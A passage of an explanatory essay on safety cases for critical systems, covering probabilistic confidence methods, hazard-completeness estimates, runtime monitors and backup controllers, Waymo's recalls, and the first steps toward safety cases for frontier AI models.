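With a q of 0.9, the worst-case figure for each of these stages is 93 percent. Multiplying the five figures gives about 69 percent, but that is too pessimistic, because the worst value of f differs from stage to stage and the aircraft has only one value of f. The chance of getting through all five stages is at least 90 percent. It is less comfortable that the evidence protecting later passengers comes from flights that carried earlier ones.

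Choosing the worst value of f guards against overconfidence. Someone who knew nothing about f might instead consider every value from zero to one equally likely. That would make them overconfident, even though it sounds pessimistic to assume that a faulty system would fail half the time on average. After 1,000 successes, they would be 99.99 percent sure that the system was fault-free, because nearly all the faults they had imagined would have caused a failure by then. But they would have learned little about faults that rarely cause failures.

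After a single critical failure, the probability that the system is fault-free is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate, because engineers normally withdraw and repair the product after such a failure, and the repaired version needs a new argument. The engineers can also try to show that a design fault did not cause the failure, or that the fault causes failures rarely enough to be acceptable. Rushby cites a model by Peter Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect.

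The formula also assumes that f stays the same. But the joints of the Aloha Airlines aircraft weakened with age, so millions of safe flights by newer aircraft were poor evidence of its safety. If a missed hazard depends on age, or on conditions the fleet hasn't yet met, the worst-case figure is no longer guaranteed.

Experience with a system can carry over to new conditions to a limited extent if there is reason to think the system is no less safe there. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that moves to an area where difficult situations are less common. The assessors begin with 80 percent confidence in the car. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new area, their confidence is 84 percent if the car has no record from the old area, and 90 percent if it completed 1,000 scenarios there without a failure. Experience from the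 old area beyond those 1,000 scenarios would add almost nothing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes similar work on reusing a car's record after a software update.

### Where the 0.9 comes from

All these results depend on q, and the worst-case method does not protect against a team that overestimates it. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to justify a value. An organization might point to similar products, made by the same process, that proved fault-free. Or it might know roughly how many faults its developers introduce and what share its checks usually catch. Either way, nobody can be certain that an earlier product was fault-free or that all its faults were found. Strigini and Povyakalo therefore also work with "quasi-fault-freeness", which allows a tiny chance of failure. They admit that the necessary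 data is not widely available, though companies with good internal records may have it.

Critical software should have almost no accidents, so counting them is not an adequate test of the theory. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed testing it by experiment instead.

Rushby argues that the theory at least explains why aircraft certification has worked so well, and challenges people who reject probabilities to offer an equally credible explanation. The challenge is reasonable, but a theory that fits a good safety record afterward may still be a poor guide to the next aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the 737 MAX crashes don't refute the theory, because Boeing wasn't following established safety requirements, and add that their methods can't work without a genuine safety culture. But assessors have to choose q before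 they know whether a company has followed its own procedures. Failing to follow them is one way a system can end up faulty, so q has to allow for that possibility.

### Adding up the doubts in an argument

Another way to arrive at q is to estimate confidence in each part of the safety case and combine the results. The simplest method is the sum of doubts, where doubt is one minus confidence. In a deductive step, the claim can be false only if at least one of its subclaims or side claims is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, so the doubt about the claim is at most the sum of the doubts beneath it, whether or not those doubts are related.

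Suppose a team has identified ten hazards and is 99 percent confident that it has dealt with each one. Its total doubt about them is at most 0.10. But the step also needs the side claim that there are no other hazards. If the team is 90 percent confident of that, the side claim adds as much doubt as all ten hazards together, and the limit on total doubt doubles to 0.20. Raising confidence in each of the ten subclaims to 99.9 percent would lower the limit only to 0.11, and no further work on the known hazards could bring it below 0.10.

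The method becomes less useful as an argument grows. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, each step rests on three subclaims and a side claim, and the team has 99 percent confidence in every item at the bottom. The upper limit on doubt is 0.04 after one level, 0.16 after two and 0.64 after three. After four levels it reaches 1, so no confidence is guaranteed. Removing a whole branch would raise the calculated confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby rightly answer that removing a necessary branch leaves a gap that somebody then has to repair, but the calculation alone won't reveal that gap.

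In August 2025 they stopped recommending the sum of doubts for general use, along with a similar method that multiplies confidences. Their new method depends on why a claim has several subclaims. If the subclaims are independent ways to support the same claim, such as testing and static analysis, they multiply the doubts. With 95 percent confidence from testing and 90 percent from analysis, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percent. If the subclaims cover different hazards, they average the confidences, weighting each by its hazard's share of the total concern. In their example, confidences of 90, 95 and 80 percent with weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent give an overall confidence of 90.5 percent.

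The average is a sensible measure of how much of the concern the team has removed, but it isn't always the probability that the system is safe. If the system will face all three hazards and the subclaims can fail independently, the chance that all three subclaims are true is only 68 percent. The older methods seem closer to what an assessor needs to know when the claim is that the team has dealt with every hazard.

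Under the new method, the team still multiplies the result by its confidence in the side claim. If the team is 90 percent confident that its list of hazards is complete, it can be at most 90 percent confident in the conclusion, however good the rest of the case is.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Many other researchers have proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety case. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, both of NASA, published a study of twelve such methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, and most of the others used theories of evidence that distinguish disbelief from ignorance. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the examples that the inventors had used to illustrate their methods, and found that all twelve methods could produce implausible results.

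In one example, the safety argument listed two hazards of a system, with a side claim that the list was complete. With 85 percent confidence in the side claim, the method gave 89.5 percent confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the side claim to 0.01 percent, confidence that the system was safe fell only to 86.4 percent. People using the method could therefore be almost certain that they had missed a hazard and still conclude that the system was probably safe.

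Other examples involved averaging the confidence in subclaims. If nineteen subclaims are strong and one is very weak, the average is high, even though an error in the weak one may be enough to cause an accident. The average can also depend on how people divide the argument. Two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 percent have an average of 72.5 percent. If somebody splits the first into ten subclaims, each at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent.

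Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these methods combine two tasks, judging whether an argument is sound and measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, soundness is judged first, so a case with a very weak subclaim, or with almost no confidence in its list of hazards, would be rejected before anyone calculated a number. Their new method also handles the example with two hazards much better. It gives 76.5 percent when confidence in the list is 85 percent, and 0.009 percent when confidence is 0.01 percent. They call the example with ten smaller subclaims contrived, because a tenth of the evidence should give less confidence than all of it.

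The reply works for extreme cases but less well for moderate ones. Suppose that nineteen subclaims have 99 percent confidence and one has 80 percent, and that the assessors decide 80 percent is just high enough to accept. With equal weights, the average is 98 percent, and someone who sees only that figure won't notice the weak subclaim. Someone also has to choose the threshold, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* identifies several places where one would have been needed. For the ten smaller subclaims, the method gives the right answer only if people remember to lower their confidence in each one.

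Graydon and Holloway also complained that inventors usually supported a method with an example that gave a plausible answer, instead of testing it in an experiment or against historical cases. They concluded that the methods needed more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) describes a newer method, in which people divide their opinion of a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The researchers vary the opinion of one assumption and find that when confidence in it falls, so does confidence in the top claim. The check is useful because one of the older methods barely reacted to such a change, but it doesn't show that the resulting figures are accurate.

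Numbers can help when people would otherwise use vague words. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials understood "fair chance" in different ways. But they also mention the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose managers trusted calculated risks over engineers' concerns about its seals in cold weather. In a safety case, these methods are probably most defensible for comparing parts of the same argument to find the ones that need work.

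### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation can give a very small risk and still depend on a mistaken theory or an overlooked cause. In 2010 the researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that for very small risks, the chance of such a mistake can matter far more than the calculated figure. One of their examples was the argument that the Large Hadron Collider could not destroy the Earth. Their formula has two parts:

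risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose that engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion (10^-9), but there is a one in a thousand chance that their argument is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds about 10^-9 to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 10^-3 × 10^-3, or 10^-6. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would barely change the total.

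Rushby's formula for a single use, f(1 − q), is the special case in which the risk is zero if the argument is sound. In both formulas, the hardest number to justify is the risk if the argument is flawed. A flaw doesn't make an accident certain, or even likely. For example, a team may have tested the wrong version of a program, but the change made after that version may be harmless. If an aircraft has made millions of safe flights, its record also limits how dangerous a hidden fault could be under similar conditions. Something that nobody has tried before has no such record, so a critic can reasonably insist on a higher estimate of the risk.

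A second argument can help if it doesn't share the flaws of the first. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second part of the formula falls to 10^-9. But if a tenth of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed is about one in ten thousand, and that part falls only to 10^-7. Two teams that start from the same list of hazards could easily share a tenth of their flaws. A system and the separate monitor meant to catch its errors can also share flaws.

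### Estimating how many hazards are missing

The engineers in the earlier infusion pump example assumed a 10 percent chance of an unlisted fault. Capture-recapture, which researchers used at the London anticoagulation clinic, can replace part of that guess with data. Ecologists developed the method to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, then catch a second sample and count how many are already marked.

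Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards, there are about 60 in total (40 × 30 / 20). The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so they missed about 10.

The estimate is rough even if everything goes well. By a standard formula for the margin of error, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 70, so the teams may have missed almost nothing or as many as 20 hazards. The method also relies on several assumptions:

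- Both teams are looking for hazards in the same system, and it doesn't change between the searches.
- The teams work independently, so that one team is no more likely to find a hazard because the other found it.
- No hazards are much harder than the rest for both teams to find.
- Somebody can tell reliably whether two entries describe the same hazard.

When teams think alike, the estimate is too low. They find the same obvious hazards, which increases the overlap, and they miss the same obscure ones. Suppose the system has another 20 hazards that neither team could have found because they don't appear on the drawings both teams used. The teams' lists and the estimate of 60 would be unchanged, but the true total would be 80. The estimate is too high if the teams specialize. A team of electricians and a team of nurses, for example, might have little overlap because each finds hazards the other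 doesn't look for.

The clinic's estimate of 190 risks could be wrong in either direction. The shared facilitators and diagram probably made it too low, but any matches the researchers missed would have made it too high. The estimate is good evidence that both lists were far from complete, but it doesn't reliably show how many risks remained.

Showing that a list is complete takes much more overlap between the teams' findings than most people would expect. Suppose the teams had found 40 and 30 hazards, with 29 in common. They would have 41 different hazards and an estimated total of 41.4. If the number of missing hazards varies randomly around the expected 0.4, there is about a one in three chance that at least one is missing. The teams could therefore be only about two-thirds confident that their combined list is complete, before allowing for shared blind spots.

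### The chance that the next event is new

Once a system is in use, incident reports provide another way to estimate what people have missed. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is the number of types that have occurred exactly once divided by the total number of incidents. I. J. Good published this method in 1953 and credited the main idea to Alan Turing.

Suppose a hospital has 500 reports about its infusion pumps, and 15 types of event appear in only one report each. The chance that the next report will describe a new type is about 15 in 500, or 3 percent. To see why, imagine setting aside one of the 500 reports at random. The chance that it describes a type of event found in none of the other 499 is exactly 15 in 500. The next report should be about as likely to describe a type found in none of the 500.

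This reasoning assumes that each report is an independent sample from the same mixture of events, and that staff report every type of event and classify events consistently. When the people who write reports think alike, the estimate will usually be too low. If they all regard a missed dose as too trivial to report, that type of event won't appear in the count. If they force unusual events into familiar categories, fewer types will appear only once. If several people report the same unusual event, it will look as if it happened more than once. But if two nurses use different names for the same event, they can create two apparently rare types, and the estimate will be too high.

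The method estimates the chance of a new type of event, but not how many types remain unseen or how serious they are. The 3 percent could represent one unseen type that accounts for 3 percent of events, or 300 types that each account for one in 10,000. A fatal fault that causes one event in a million would add almost nothing to the figure, and 500 reports would almost certainly not include it. The method is therefore much better for showing that a hospital has more to learn than for showing that its pumps can't kill anyone.

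The estimate also holds only while the mix of events stays the same. If the hospital replaces its pumps after the 500th report, all 500 reports describe the old pumps, and the chance that the next report is a surprise may be much higher than 3 percent.

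## Systems that learn or work in open environments

The maker of a self-driving car may change the software several times a year, and the streets around the car change every day, sometimes without the maker knowing. Rushby argues that a safety case depends on two "bedrock assumptions". One is that people can predict how the system will behave in the world. The other is that, with enough effort, they can come close to a complete understanding of that behavior, which is what indefeasibility requires. Rushby considers these assumptions credible only if the system and its surroundings are both fully predictable.

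### How aviation keeps its systems predictable

Safety arguments for traditional aircraft systems come close to indefeasibility. Engineers can model the flow of air over a wing extremely accurately. Flaps and landing gear are simple devices that fail in familiar ways, and the people involved are trained pilots and controllers who follow set procedures.

Design rules provide the rest of the predictability. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires aircraft systems to be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always lead to the same behavior. This limits how programmers can schedule tasks and how much they can use processor features that make timing hard to predict, such as caches and multiple cores.

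The requirement also affects control laws, the formulas that turn commands and sensor readings into movements of the ailerons and other surfaces. An airliner needs different formulas for slow flight in warm, dense air after takeoff and for flight near the speed of sound in cold, thin air. A single adaptive law could adjust itself during flight, but its behavior would be too hard to predict. Manufacturers instead use as many as 30 laws, each certified separately, with complex rules for moving smoothly between them.

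This caution has some basis in the crash of one of NASA's X-15 rocket planes, which killed its pilot. Later analysis implicated the plane's adaptive controller. According to Rushby, the controller had no fault of its own, and the problem was how it behaved when one of the plane's control surfaces had lost 80 percent of its effectiveness. To foresee that, analysts would have had to consider each possible fault together with every way the controller might have adapted to it.

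Aviation therefore satisfies the bedrock assumptions largely by rejecting designs that would violate them. This works for a wing flap, but not for a product meant to handle situations nobody specified.

### Four ways the assumptions fail

The vision system of a self-driving car learns from examples to recognize pedestrians, signs and lanes. Engineers don't write its rules and can't easily read them off the trained network. Tiny changes to an image can make such a network misclassify it, so a car might miss a stop sign. Suppose a network recognizes 99.9 percent of the stop signs in a test. The result is accurate, but nobody can explain why the network succeeded, so nobody knows which other signs it will recognize. This doubt is an undercutting defeater. The defeat is graduated if more images of the same kind would help, and noetic if the network relies on something all the images share, such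 as dry weather.

A system's behavior can also change after approval. Waymo had designed its self-driving cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, a car stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights could now classify itself as blocking the bus and drive past it while children might be getting off. The feature for making way was old, and it became dangerous only when the predictions changed. Experience with the earlier software, however extensive, was no evidence about how the old feature would work with the new predictions. This is the same undercutting, noetic defeater as in the example of the team that tested the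 wrong version.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a product may depend on another company's AI model, which can change without notice. The company that makes the product then can't freeze the configuration that its safety case describes.

In an open environment, it is hard to justify the side claim that the list of hazards is complete. A driver in San Francisco filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers during a traffic break, in which patrol cars deliberately slow down all the traffic behind them. An analyst could easily list roadblocks and ambulances with sirens but not think of traffic breaks. Any dangerous event missing from the list is a rebutting defeater for the claim of completeness.

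Finally, people may combine systems that nobody assessed together. Rushby's example is several medical devices attached to one patient. Suppose a pump delivers a painkiller that can slow breathing, and a monitor stops the pump if the patient's blood oxygen falls. A nurse then connects a third device that supplies extra oxygen. The patient's breathing slows, but the oxygen reading stays high, so the monitor stops the pump late. All three devices work as designed. Their interaction is a defeater that undercuts the step from "each device is safe" to "the patient is safe", and further tests of the separate devices wouldn't remove it.

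### Rare events and the standards for automated driving

Cars can keep meeting new kinds of rare event even after many miles of driving. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds that a car might mishandle, and each happens about once in 10 million miles. After 10 million miles, the cars will have met about 630 of them. Now suppose there are 100,000 kinds, and each happens about once in a billion miles. The cars still meet a rare event about every 10,000 miles, but after 10 million miles they will have met only about 1,000 kinds, and nearly every rare event they meet will still be of a new kind.

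Early test results would look much the same in both cases. After 300,000 miles, the engineers would have recorded about 30 rare events, with few or no repeats. Only much more driving would show whether repeats were becoming common. Until then, the engineers could fix every problem they found without knowing whether they had fixed most of the problems or hardly any.

The car industry standard ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a failed brake controller. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, because the car's perception, decisions or specification weren't good enough (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, 2025). It divides scenarios according to whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The engineers search for unknown hazardous scenarios, and make the known ones safe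 by changing the design or restricting the car's use. They must then argue, for instance from long trials on varied roads, that the remaining risk is acceptable, but they don't have to prove that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and leaves the company considerable freedom in how to make it. It includes long lists of hazards and pitfalls, but the lists aren't meant to be complete. Once the product is in use, the company must track measurements connected to the claims in the case, such as how often cars misjudge a cyclist's path, and revise the case if the measurements contradict it.

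Neither standard requires indefeasibility on the strict reading. Together they come close to requiring it on the search reading, and they also require the search to continue after approval.

Chen and colleagues hope to get closer to completeness with a template that divides development into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and then into smaller stages. For each stage, the team considers six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This should prevent a team from forgetting a whole category, but the list under each heading can still be incomplete. "Environment", for example, includes conditions as different as floods, parades and misplaced traffic cones. Chen and colleagues themselves say that the conditions in which a car operates are too varied to test exhaustively.

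### Waymo's school buses, floods and construction zones

On November 17, 2025, Waymo finished updating the software that had made its cars illegally pass school buses. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed in December that its fixes were sufficient, and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But the NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on January 12 and 14, 2026, about two months after the update.

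Coglianese (2026) reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that the regulator had begun to review whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it knew of happened after the fix, according to NHTSA's *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*. This doesn't show that the fix made matters worse, because the defective release was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the period after it. The fix may also have removed one cause and left others. St-Pierre (2026) reported in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. Still, the incidents after the fix defeat the claim that it was a sufficient remedy.

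Waymo had a similar experience with construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On May 18, seven of its cars near San Francisco drove between cones into closed lanes. Some cars had failed to recognize the construction or given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return to freeways on June 25.

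In November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" despite corrective measures (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said that nobody was hurt and the cars hadn't hit anything. It then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

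Floods were a third problem. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit came to water too deep to cross. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but kept going.

Any sensible list of driving hazards would include school buses, construction and floods. These failures came from details within those categories, such as a car that stops for a school bus and wrongly concludes that it is obstructing the bus. An analyst can finish a list of hazards and still have listed few of the ways each one could arise, so completeness is much harder to justify than it appears from a tidy hazard log.

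Other accidents involve well-known hazards, so the issue is the strength of the evidence rather than whether every hazard has been found. In January 2026, according to NHTSA, a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Driving instructors routinely warn about this hazard. The safety case has to show that the car drives slowly enough near schools and brakes quickly enough.

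### Monitors and simple backup controllers

Engineers can sometimes argue that a system is safe even if they can't predict what its most complicated part will do. They add a monitor, a small program that checks whether an important property still holds and raises an alarm if it doesn't. A monitor is often simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.

In the simplex architecture, a complex main controller normally runs the system, and a simple, well-understood backup can take over. The backup can keep the system safe only if it takes over in certain states, which engineers call its envelope, so a monitor has to switch to it before the system leaves the envelope. If a learned controller steers a warehouse robot and the backup only applies the brakes, the monitor has to act while the robot still has room to stop. The safety case can then rely on the brakes and the monitor, and needs to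 include very little about the learned controller.

The choice of property matters a great deal. In 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains that two computers managed the fuel. Both had known faults, and the one the system rated healthier couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored such alarms unless both fuel computers had failed. The pilots landed safely in Amsterdam.

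A monitor that checked whether each computer met its own specification could easily have missed this, because the mistake was in the rules for judging which computer was healthy. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors instead check properties taken directly from the safety case, such as whether every engine's tank contains enough fuel.

A good property is harder to find for a car, because the monitor has no independent source of information about what is on the road. Rushby suggests partial checks. If the map shows a gas station on the left and an intersection ahead, the monitor can check that the vision system reports them. Passing this check shows that the vision system is working to some extent, but not that it will notice a pedestrian. Another monitor could compare the car's situation with a compact record of earlier trips and raise an alarm when the situation is unfamiliar. That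 would catch some hazards that nobody had listed. But it would probably have missed the school-bus problem, since a stopped school bus is a familiar sight. A rule against moving while the bus's lights flash would have been more useful there.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) combine several guards in a template for systems with learned components. One guard checks the environment, another the health of the component, and a third its behavior. The template also includes a side claim that this combination is adequate, so the team again has to argue that it hasn't left anything out.

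### How much a second channel helps

Littlewood and Rushby worked out how much a simple second channel can reduce the chance of failure. Their work grew out of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of software and had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is much simpler and uses fixed wiring.

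As with two safety arguments that share flaws, engineers can't simply multiply the failure rates of two channels, because a demand that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely the simple channel is to be "perfect", their word for fault-free, rather than how often it fails.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

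- The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
- In the worst case, an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance of system failure is therefore at most the chance that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.
- B's imperfection is a fact about its whole design, not about this demand. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail this time, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

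This gives the bound:

p(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

In the original definition, p_B is the probability that the second channel, B, is imperfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 percent chance of being imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000. Rushby's 2017 paper describes p_B as confidence that B is not faulty. This must be a slip, since greater confidence in the backup would then make the bound worse.

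In practice, nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and assessors' doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the developers of B may have misunderstood them too. Littlewood and Rushby collect such shared doubts in a separate probability, C, and assume pessimistically that a shared fault would make the system fail every time:

p(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

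They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound in the example to about two in 100,000. Suppose the engineers then improve both channels until p_A and p_B are each one in 10,000. The product falls to one in 100 million, but the bound stays just above one in 100,000 because of C.

An overlooked hazard usually belongs in C, because neither channel's requirements cover a hazard that nobody thought of. A second channel therefore protects well against mistakes in carrying out the requirements, but much less well against gaps in them. The bound also helps little if a car's monitor gets its information from the same learned vision system as the main controller. Nobody could credibly claim that such a monitor was perfect, and an error in the vision system would affect both channels.

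Monitors can also act when they shouldn't. Shutting down a reactor unnecessarily costs money, but a car that brakes suddenly on a freeway may cause a crash. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat false alarms as a separate kind of failure, with its own rate and consequences.

### Air France 447

A backup controller is useful only if there is something safe for it to do. On June 1, 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured the airspeed of Air France flight 447. The autopilot detected the problem and handed control to the pilots, as its designers intended. Without airspeed data, pilots are supposed to hold the aircraft's pitch and thrust constant. This was difficult in cloud and turbulence, and the margin between flying too slowly and too fast was small at that altitude. The pilot at the controls misunderstood the situation and stalled the plane, which fell into the ocean, killing everyone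 aboard.

Rushby imagines a future autopilot that offers to keep the plane straight and level while the pilots look for the fault. This might well have saved flight 447, but nobody could guarantee it, because the wing's performance is uncertain without a reliable airspeed. Although the monitor worked, the system had no assured controller to switch to.

The best available fallback would be to estimate airspeed. Rushby suggests combining GPS ground speed and altitude with the last good airspeed data, and using fixed pitch and thrust settings as a last resort. The estimate could be wrong if, for example, the wind had changed. The safety case for this fallback would be weaker than the case for normal flight.

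A self-driving car is in an easier position than an airliner because it can often stop. But stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a tunnel, on a railway crossing or among fast traffic has moved from one hazard to another, so the team has to assess stopping as carefully as ordinary driving.

### Gathering evidence during operation

Rushby proposes doing some of the assurance while the system is running instead of during design, and calls this "runtime certification". In one example, software acting as one of an airliner's two pilots asks the human pilot to lower the landing gear, then checks that the gear is down and locked within a reasonable time. If it isn't, the software can repeat the request, lower the gear itself or abandon the landing. The software chooses its actions using general rules of flight, so programmers don't have to script every possible misunderstanding between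 the two pilots. The safety case depends on the rules being right and the software applying them correctly.

The same idea could help with medical devices that are first used together at a patient's bedside. They could exchange their safety cases electronically and restrict their behavior if the combination would endanger the patient. In the painkiller example, though, this would work only if the monitor's case included the assumption that the patient wasn't receiving extra oxygen.

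*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how a safety case could change along with the system. Its example is a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear store. The robot slows down if the radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits for retrieval above a higher one. Monitors track particular claims in the safety case. A claim reopens if a sensor violates an assumption or if confidence in the claim falls below a set level, such as 95 percent. After a software update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain ones, and decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance to safety.

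So far, the researchers have implemented only the design stage, with software that updates parts of the written argument when a formal analysis changes. Monitoring during operation is still planned. It will detect only violations of assumptions that somebody has written down, so it should be good at showing that a known condition no longer holds but poor at revealing one that nobody considered.

### Which requirement to relax

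Rushby accepts that safety cases for autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings "cannot be watertight". Something in the usual standard has to give, and there are three main candidates:

- **Indefeasibility.** The team accepts that it may have overlooked hazards or objections.
- **The claim.** The team claims less, for example that the car is safe on city streets in dry weather, or that it crashes no more often than a human driver.
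- **The evidence threshold.** The team keeps its claim and still tries to cover everything that matters, but accepts weaker evidence on some points.

Waymo has repeatedly narrowed the claim. On the day of the flood incident, it stopped its cars from driving at times and places where fast roads were more likely to flood, and in November 2026 it stopped them from using freeways. This is often the quickest honest response to a defeater, because the company can act before it understands the cause. But the narrower claim holds only if the car stays within the new limits, and a restriction based on the weather won't keep it off a road flooded by a burst water main on a dry day.

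Rushby prefers to lower the evidence threshold but insists that "we must remain sure that nothing has been overlooked". That makes sense for flight 447, because engineers know which quantities affect a wing. They can therefore list the sources of error in an estimated airspeed and accept that the estimate is rough.

On an open road, the distinction no longer holds. The side claim that the team has found all the hazards also needs evidence, and good evidence is hardest to get for that claim. Lowering the threshold for it would in effect relax indefeasibility, but if the team keeps that threshold high and lowers it only for other claims, it may never be able to approve the car. Rushby's proposal therefore works best where the hazards are known and the measurements are poor.

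Rushby gives two reasons for keeping indefeasibility even so. First, by the survival formula, testing is worth much more when people already have some confidence that a system is free of serious faults, and Rushby sees no credible source of that confidence except evidence and argument. Second, unless the team and its critics have made "a comprehensive attempt to think of everything that can go wrong", the faults may be in the cases they overlooked. Both are good reasons to read indefeasibility as a requirement to search thoroughly, but they don't show that anyone can be sure the search succeeded.

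### Licensing, mass testing and continual updating

Human drivers get their licenses without a safety case. An examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, but can infer a lot because people are alike in many ways. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a coat will almost certainly stop for one in a carnival costume. An examiner can't assume this about a learned vision system, so a driving test would be much weaker evidence for a machine. Unlike a human driver's faults, a machine's faults are also shared across its fleet. For example, seven Waymo cars made the same kind of mistake on the same day.

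But a practical advantage of licensing is that an authority can restrict or withdraw permission because of how a system behaves. California didn't have to prove what was wrong with Waymo's software before banning its cars from freeways.

Mass testing counts failures, so it needs no argument about how the software works. Rushby's figure for human drivers is about 165,000 miles between crashes, and a plausible goal for automated cars is to do better. If crashes are independent and conditions don't change, about 500,000 miles without a crash would establish this with 95 percent confidence, and a test of that length is quite practical. Deaths are much rarer, at roughly one per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so the same calculation requires about 300 million miles without a death. A software update may then make some of those miles irrelevant, as happened on a small scale with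 Waymo's August 2025 release.

Testing can also support a claim that a fleet is safer than human drivers on average even though a particular danger remains. For example, a fleet could crash less often than human drivers and still pass stopped school buses. Whether that is acceptable depends on the safety case's top claim, and parents may reasonably want more than a good average.

A continually updated safety case seems the most promising of the three, because it can include test results and give a licensing authority reasons to extend or restrict permission. Rushby notes that investigating one automated car's crash can improve the software in every car, whereas human drivers learn only from their own experience.

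Updating takes time, though. Waymo dates the first known school-bus event to September 22, 2025, and finished installing its fix eight weeks later, after 12 citations. The company therefore has to decide in advance which open doubts are serious enough to stop the cars. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, every open doubt blocks the top claim, so Waymo would have to park its whole fleet whenever a new video raised a safety concern. But if it always kept driving until it had found the cause, passengers and pedestrians would bear the risk during the investigation.

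## Safety cases for the most capable AI models

Unlike Waymo, which knows that its software will drive a car, a company that trains a general-purpose AI model doesn't know what customers will use it for. They might use it to write speeches or to edit the control software of a power station. The company also discovers much of what the model can do only after training. Rushby's basic assumptions, that people can predict a system's behavior and come close to fully understanding it, look even weaker for these models than for self-driving cars, but several AI companies have started to write safety cases anyway.

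### How the idea reached AI companies

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the current interest in safety cases for AI to 2024, when Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. recommended them on the grounds that other dangerous industries already used them. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them part of its research program the same year. Two leading AI companies, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have included them in their published safety frameworks.

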